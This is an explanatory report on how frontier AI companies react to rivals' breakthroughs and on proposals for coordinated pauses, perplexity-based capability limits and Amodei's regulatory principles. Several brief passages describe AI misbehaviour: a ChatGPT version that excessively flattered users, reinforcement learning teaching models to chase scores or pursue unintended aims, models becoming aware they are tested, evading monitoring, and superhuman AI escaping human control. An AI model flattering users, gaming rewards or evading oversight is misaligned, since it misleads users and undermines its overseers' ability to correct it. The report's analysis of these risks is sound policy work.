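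The committee's vote is not evidence of how a real committee would vote, because the writers chose the outcome both times. The scenario is a forecast, and its value is in the steps of its argument: a company comes to depend on its model for research, the warning is ambiguous, and the lead is too short for a long investigation. Readers can check each step against real events. OpenAI and Anthropic both depend heavily on their models for research, and the first evidence about Astra's hacking ability was ambiguous. But OpenAI responded by tightening its rules, which is closer to the slowdown ending.

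The group wants companies to choose caution. In July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), which also reported that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* may therefore influence the decisions it describes. Its warning could make leaders more careful, but its portrayal of a Chinese company two months behind could also make them hurry.

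*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from AI Futures Project, describes a closer race, in which OpenBrain has two strong competitors that are each only one month behind. A company with a one-month lead would have lost more than a third of it with a pause like OpenAI's 11-day one in September, and all of it with a delay like Anthropic's six-week one to pre-training. Pauses that did companies little harm in 2026 could lose them first place in such a race.

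### RAND's exercises

RAND's Infinite Potential exercises each last about two hours and start just after an AI crisis. RAND's Richard Girven wrote that the team had run 52 sessions of nine scenarios in a year, for more than 1,400 player hours, which implies about 13 players per session. He described the goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to a sudden breakthrough. Players act as the US president's senior security advisers. They first learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading US company claims to have crossed a threshold for AGI and asks the government for support. RAND ran the scenario six times.

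Players often recommended helping AI companies go faster by investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and some also suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or classified data. Players most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up US progress or hold China back, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the US lead to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought that whoever built AGI first would gain a lasting advantage supported more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

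The exercise is about advisers, so it shows more about what company leaders might hear from Washington than about what they would choose. A chief executive who asked for help after a breakthrough might receive money, electricity and data that made racing easier, along with pressure to race. The players also wanted a way to check quickly whether the company's claim was true. Without one, a government could react to a rival's breakthrough that never happened.

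Other exercises in the *Infinite Potential* series are less like the situation a company board would face. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran a robot insurgency scenario four times, again with players as senior US officials. In ten exercises by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), 119 people, mostly officials and experts, responded to an AI-related biological threat.

RAND also has a scenario about business and civil society. According to Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential* (2026), players "took on roles as" leaders in those fields, so they may not have been real chief executives. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) combined five tabletop exercises with interviews and a review of earlier research. It recommends that frontier developers have separate risk teams, formal routes for raising concerns with senior people, and documented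 safety cases. These are sensible preparations for a close race, but the recommendations do not show whether leaders would listen to their risk teams.

### What games cannot show

In October 2026 Axios reported that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately rehearsing their responses to a rogue AI that damaged services such as banking, power or telecommunications, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through "a range of potential scenarios". The results would be better evidence than games played by students or officials, because these leaders would make the real decisions, but the companies have not published them. The exercises also seem to focus on accidents and how Congress might react, rather than on a rival's breakthrough.

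Even a game with real chief executives would leave out much of what would influence their decisions. Players in a two-hour session do not risk their jobs, savings or reputations by stopping, or a real disaster by continuing. A player may race because it makes the game more interesting, or pause because colleagues are watching. Real leaders would also have days or weeks to sleep, consult experts, run more tests and call a rival.

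Players also accept the facilitator's facts as true, such as that a competitor is two months away from AGI. Real leaders would have rumours, leaked documents and benchmark scores, and would have to decide how much to believe. That judgement may affect whether they race more than anything the games test.

The games are better at revealing problems people had not prepared for. For example, the Two Moonshots players discovered they needed someone who could verify a company's claim to have built AGI.

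### Google after ChatGPT

Companies have had several scares about rivals. These episodes show how leaders behave when they fear losing market share, but they involved real money, staff and, in some cases, safety reviews.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had similar technology but had kept it from the public, partly because its leaders feared that a chatbot's false statements would damage the company's reputation. Three weeks later, The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". The company moved staff from research, trust and safety, and other departments to help develop and release AI products.

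In January 2023 the newspaper reported that Google planned to show more than 20 new products that year. Google had written that it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take, and it had a fast track for reviewing whether products were fair and ethical. It announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, a day before Microsoft announced one for its Bing search engine. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March, 16 weeks after ChatGPT's release.

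Some of the people who did safety work at Google said it suffered. In April 2023 Bloomberg, which had spoken to 18 current and former employees, reported that one tester had called Bard a "pathological liar" and another had warned that its scuba diving advice could cause serious injury or death. Bloomberg also reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance team, had overruled her own staff's risk assessment, which said Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

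Both accounts could be accurate, since leaders can read a full list of risks and still launch. Within about four months, Google had changed who worked on safety, how long reviews took and how much risk it accepted. It did this for a product that posed no catastrophic danger. A model that could help people make weapons might have met more resistance inside the company. Still, the episode shows that a company can relax its standards without formally abandoning them.

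### Meta after DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled leading American ones. DeepSeek said R1 had cost far less to train. Meta had built its AI strategy on publishing the best free models, and R1 was also free and better than Meta's.

Within a week, The Information reported that Meta had set up four "war rooms" of engineers. Two studied how DeepSeek had made its models cheaper to train and run. A third tried to work out what data DeepSeek had used, and the fourth considered redesigning Meta's Llama models along similar lines. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that DeepSeek had done several new things that Meta was still digesting and hoped to use.

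Meta released its next models, Llama 4, on Saturday 5 April 2025. The company had entered a version tuned for conversation in a popular public ranking, where it scored much better than the version people could download. The ranking's operators said Meta had not followed their policy as they expected. Meta denied rumours that it had trained the models on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit".

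There is no good public evidence that Meta cut safety work because of DeepSeek. Meta published its safety framework two weeks after R1 came out, but it had promised long before to publish one by that month. The clearest damage was to the honesty of its measurements. That could matter a great deal in a race to AGI, because leaders would use published scores to judge how close their rivals were, and an inflated score could make a competitor believe it was losing.

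Meta could also study DeepSeek's model because DeepSeek had published it. A company that feared a rival's unreleased model could not examine it, and would have to guess what the rival had or spy to find out.

### OpenAI's "code red"

Google alarmed OpenAI in late 2025. Its Gemini 3 model, released on 18 November, beat OpenAI's models on many public tests. On 1 December Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the company was in a "code red" and had to improve ChatGPT quickly. According to The Wall Street Journal, he postponed work on advertising, on AI agents for health and shopping, and on a personal assistant called Pulse. He encouraged staff to move temporarily to the ChatGPT team and set up daily calls for those responsible for improving it.

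OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had turned down some employees' requests for more time to improve it. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the company had been working on the model for many months and that the code red was not the reason for releasing it that week.

The memo mostly diverted people and attention from new products. No public report shows that OpenAI moved safety researchers or shortened its safety tests. But The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman wanted to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", meaning data on which answers people prefer. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn a version of ChatGPT that flattered people excessively, which it partly blamed on a new training signal based on users' ratings. A company that responds to a rival by training its model harder on what pleases customers may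 weaken the behaviour it wants, even if it cancels no safety tests.

An earlier launch provides stronger evidence of rushed testing. OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives wanted to get ahead of Google and gave safety staff only nine days to test the model. Staff worked 20-hour days and had no time to check their results. A later analysis reportedly found that the model was more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's published assessment rated persuasion risk as medium, a level at which its framework permitted release, and the company said it had not cut corners on safety.

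OpenAI knew the date of Google's conference in advance, so its leaders could have started the tests earlier or launched later. A sudden breakthrough at a rival would give them less warning. In the cases with evidence of harm to safety work, leaders cut the time for reviews and accepted risks that staff had flagged. Outsiders would find such changes much harder to notice than a cancelled safety programme.

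### The reaction to Astra

Within days of OpenAI's launch of Astra in September 2026, however, the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had called for slower development of increasingly capable AI, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026). Fear of a rival was only part of the cause, since Coxon's resignation and the July break-in at Hugging Face had also raised alarm.

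A public call to slow down carries little risk if everyone expects the others to continue. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, interviewed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Two months after Astra's launch, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. Its leaders had asked the whole industry to slow down, but they kept competing while they waited for an answer.

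## Could rival companies agree to slow down together?

A company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, and the world may be no safer if they carry on. If every company pauses, none loses its place. A leader who would refuse to pause alone might therefore prefer to pause with everyone else, as long as the others really did.

Game theorists call this an assurance game. The invented scores below show how good each outcome would be for one company deciding whether to pause.

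| | The rival pauses | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| The company pauses | 10 | 0 |
| The company continues | 8 | 6 |

Here the company does best by doing the same as its rival, so its choice depends on whether it trusts the rival to pause. In a prisoner's dilemma, continuing would be better whatever the rival did. If the company thinks the rival will pause with probability p, pausing scores 10p on average and continuing scores 8p + 6(1 − p), so pausing is better only if p is above 75%. That much confidence is hard to reach with several rivals. If a company has four rivals and each would independently keep its word with 90% probability, all four would pause only about 66% of the time (0.9^4).

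Inspections reduce how much trust a joint pause requires. If inspectors would catch a cheating rival soon enough for the company to restart and score 4 instead of 0, pausing becomes the better choice once p passes 50%. But some leaders may prefer getting ahead of a paused rival to pausing together. If getting ahead scored 12 instead of 8, the company would cheat even on a rival it trusted completely, unless a penalty deterred it.

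Outsiders can't easily tell whether AI leaders would want to pause even if all their rivals did. Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he thinks it can be built safely. Only the first reason would disappear if every company and country joined the pause. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say outright whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone relevant, and suspects that he would not.

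### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. It worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but it gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Greg Brockman making a similar point about the company's mission: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

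OpenAI has never announced that a rival meets the condition. By late 2026 someone could argue that Anthropic met it, because the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, largely on evidence from Anthropic. But OpenAI decides whether a project is careful enough, close enough and ahead. If Brockman is right that OpenAI has already reached AGI, no rival can reach it first.

OpenAI's promise to stop competing and help whoever is in front was made for a race with a clear leader, and it binds only OpenAI. The company now says it wants many companies to succeed, "rather than a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. That aim is reasonable but hard to combine with the promise.

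### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for several companies in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It works like this:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails the tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work too.
4. The developers analyse the danger and take precautions, and they resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

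If this scheme had existed in August 2026, Anthropic and Google might have had to stop similar work when OpenAI warned about Astra's hacking ability. A company has less reason to hide a bad result if its rivals must stop too. But one company's false alarm could delay the whole industry.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of a coordinated pause. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with each other to pause, use the same auditor and all pause if any of their models failed the auditor's tests, or pause because the law required it.

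Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to any slowdown that rests on an agreement. A joint pause is a deal between competitors to hold back products, and US courts usually condemn deals to restrict output without asking whether the companies had good reasons. Safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous work. A court might be more lenient toward a short pause over a documented danger, but executives who agreed to one would be taking a legal risk.

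Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Each company can still decide on its own to pause. Companies can also lobby together for a law, because US antitrust law generally protects joint appeals to the government.

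Employees of the frontier companies had already made such an appeal in July 2026 with their petition, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked for tools to slow AI development but not for a slowdown, so it contained no commitment that a company could break. Its signatories agreed only that the option should exist, which probably helps explain why people from competing companies signed. Two of them, Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published plans for using such an option that November.

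### Pachocki's common limits

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a limit to how capable their models may become, and commit not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. His example of a suitable milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Developers would then set another limit and milestone. He wants the limits to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other measurements.

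A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose a line has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The product of these is 0.04, and 1 divided by 0.04 is 25. Because there are four tokens, the perplexity is the fourth root of 25, or about 2.24. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.24 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1.

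OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, which is about 0.80 in this example. The loss can be converted into the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token, as in this table.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
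| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Expected in future | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

These differences look small next to the differences in ability. Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and he doesn't know what will appear near 0.70. This uncertainty is a good reason to have a limit, but it also makes the limit hard to set, since nobody can say how dangerous a model just below it would be.

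He thinks the matter is urgent because AI may soon improve pre-training. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematics problems in large numbers after one upgrade, and he believes a similar "avalanche" of advances in pre-training is conceivable as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with safety research too, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

Pachocki did not propose a number for the first limit. According to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he also did not say what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it.

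OpenAI made a concession by publishing its scores, since they show competitors how far it has got. This may help build the trust needed for a joint limit. But in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, teams take greater risks when they know a rival is just behind them, so openness without an agreement could make companies less cautious.

### What perplexity misses

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can help forecast a model's strength. But he argued that it works badly as a limit, mainly because it measures only pre-training. Reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing the pre-trained model's loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on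 the combined capability index that Anthropic uses.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's curve also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all of the company's progress came after pre-training.

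Companies could also game the score. Suppose a model gives the next word a 25% chance. If the word is one token, its perplexity is 4. If the company splits the word into two tokens and the model gives each a 50% chance, the perplexity is 2, although the whole word still has a 25% chance. For this reason, Lambert warns in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* against comparing models that use different vocabularies. A company under a limit would want its score to look worse than it is, which is easier than making it look better. It could use longer tokens or test the model on text unlike its training data.

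Even honest companies would struggle to compare results. OpenAI measures its models on a fixed sample of its own internal code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that only the slopes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves are comparable. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts this but does not rule it out.

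Kaplan's last objection is that limiting only pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. He considers that riskier because a badly designed scoring procedure can teach a model to chase scores or pursue aims its developers never intended. As evidence, he cites Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where the small Haiku 5.5 model scored 3.19 and the much larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67 (lower is better). This evidence is not strong because, as Kaplan acknowledges, Anthropic's models have also become more aware that they are being tested.

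Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity leaves out gains from later training and is hard to compare across companies, and he never proposed using it alone. Kaplan would add benchmarks of finished models, tests of how well a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. They disagree more about how to measure limits than about whether to have them. Kaplan's list would be harder to game, but it would give a company near the limit more results to dispute.

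### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei's essay of 30 November asks Congress to impose a slower pace. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describe his five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
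- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models, and officials could block training, internal use or release.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- A much more capable model could not help improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
- Officials could block models above set capability thresholds if their developers had not made matching improvements in safety.

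Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If each generation of models has to wait 60 days before it can work on the next, AI can build only about six successive generations a year, however fast the models work. With a 90-day wait, it can build about four. The rule does not limit how much better each generation is. It has little effect while people still do much of the research, because they can carry on with the previous model, and it slows progress most when AI does nearly everything.

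He prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power, but would let an agency set the threshold values. Kaplan's post gives a reason for this preference. IT之家 reports that Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, which puts them below the threshold in California's SB 53.

Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that they would constrain companies. A company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. He notes that Anthropic already keeps one framework for SB 53 and another for its own decisions. Anthropic, and then OpenAI, promised to give evaluators employee-like access, but he says neither has fully done so because both have trade secrets to protect.

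Some politicians think the plan would allow far too much. Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

### OpenAI's evolving limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published a post called *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. These limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first test would be whether it could still monitor its models. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling the idea "high-level" and saying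 that "the details will matter a lot".

Their worry goes further than Amodei's. They think that an AI far beyond human understanding could escape human control even if it had exactly the goals its developers intended, so solving alignment would not remove the need for a limit. But perplexity, the measure they prefer, is not a measure of how much smarter than people a model is, so a company could know that its model had reached 0.70 without knowing how that compares with a human expert.

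InfoCom reports that the 2026 proposal left open how to enforce the limits and what governments should do. OpenAI was more specific in 2023, when it considered the danger much further off. Its plan for governing superintelligence suggested that companies could agree to cap the yearly growth of AI capability, and that an international authority could inspect developers and demand audits.

OpenAI cited the "real competitive cost" of its September pause as a reason for shared rules. That cost is also a competitor's strongest reason to say it will slow down and then keep training.

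### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Anthropic has taken some of these steps without waiting for anyone else. It moved the pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by then. However, the company's smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time.

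Anthropic used the time to move dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and more than 100 others are following. It found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It also began restricting its most sensitive models to separate, tightly controlled computers so that their weights would be harder to steal. The number of fixes suggests the delay was useful, but it also raises the question of how secure the earlier models were.

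Anthropic waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model help improve later ones, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. A fully automated loop could still run up to 26 times a year under a 14-day limit, so the limit would do little to slow it, but it gives researchers two weeks to study a new model first. Anthropic calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

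Amodei hopes other companies will copy good practices without an agreement. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's policies attracted them, and says rivals soon take an interest in those policies. OpenAI's adoption of embedded evaluators fits this account. Copying is much safer under antitrust law than signing a deal. But embedding evaluators is a small sacrifice compared with losing six weeks of training, and no rival had announced a matching delay by early December.

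Investors did not punish Anthropic for the delay. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* cites a CNBC report that its shares rose about 9% that day. UA.News notes that there was other good news for the shares at the same time, including their addition to a major stock index. A six-week delay is also easier for shareholders to accept than a six-month one.

### Checking, penalties and companies outside an agreement

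| Plan | Who would check | What happens to a company that breaks it | Effect of companies outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter promise | OpenAI | Public criticism | OpenAI would help one careful project, but careless ones could still race |
| Coordinated pausing | The companies, a shared auditor or a regulator, depending on the version | Public pressure, loss of the agreement or a legal penalty | They could keep working and catch up |
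| OpenAI's common limits | Not specified | Not specified | They could cross a limit first |
| Amodei's law | Officials, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Officials could block its training, internal use or release | US law could not stop foreign developers training abroad |
| Anthropic's delay and wait | Mainly Anthropic | Public criticism | Any rival could use the time to gain ground |

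OpenAI's three-week silence about its October restart shows why companies could not rely on each other's word. A rival that had paused to match it would have stayed paused after OpenAI had resumed. Embedded evaluators could solve this problem if every company let them tell the others only whether training had stopped, and nothing about how the models work. At present, evaluators answer mainly to the company they are inspecting. The White House Accord does not solve the problem either, because its auditors check each company's own controls and do not compare how fast the companies are moving.

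A law would apply to Meta and SpaceX whether or not their founders agreed, which is its main advantage over a pact. It would still need a rule about which companies are large enough to be covered. In June Anthropic suggested covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A small company with an unusually good training method could fall below these thresholds.

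Chinese developers would fall outside a US law. Amodei wants tight controls on the chips China can buy, and limits on its use of data centres abroad, to preserve the American lead while American companies slow down. How long this works depends on the size of the lead. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 was about eight months behind Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If the overall lead were also eight months and Chinese companies kept up a steady pace, it would last eight months under a complete American pause, or 16 months if American companies worked at half speed. Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" for safety research could greatly reduce the danger, so China would have to join at least part of the slowdown to give him that much time.

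The lead might last longer than this arithmetic suggests, since Chinese companies learn partly from American models and would have less to copy if those models improved more slowly. Amodei also wants the US to coordinate with China on safety, and welcomes a hotline the two governments have set up for reporting AI incidents. But Chinese leaders may see little reason to trust a joint slowdown proposed by a country that is also trying to keep them behind.
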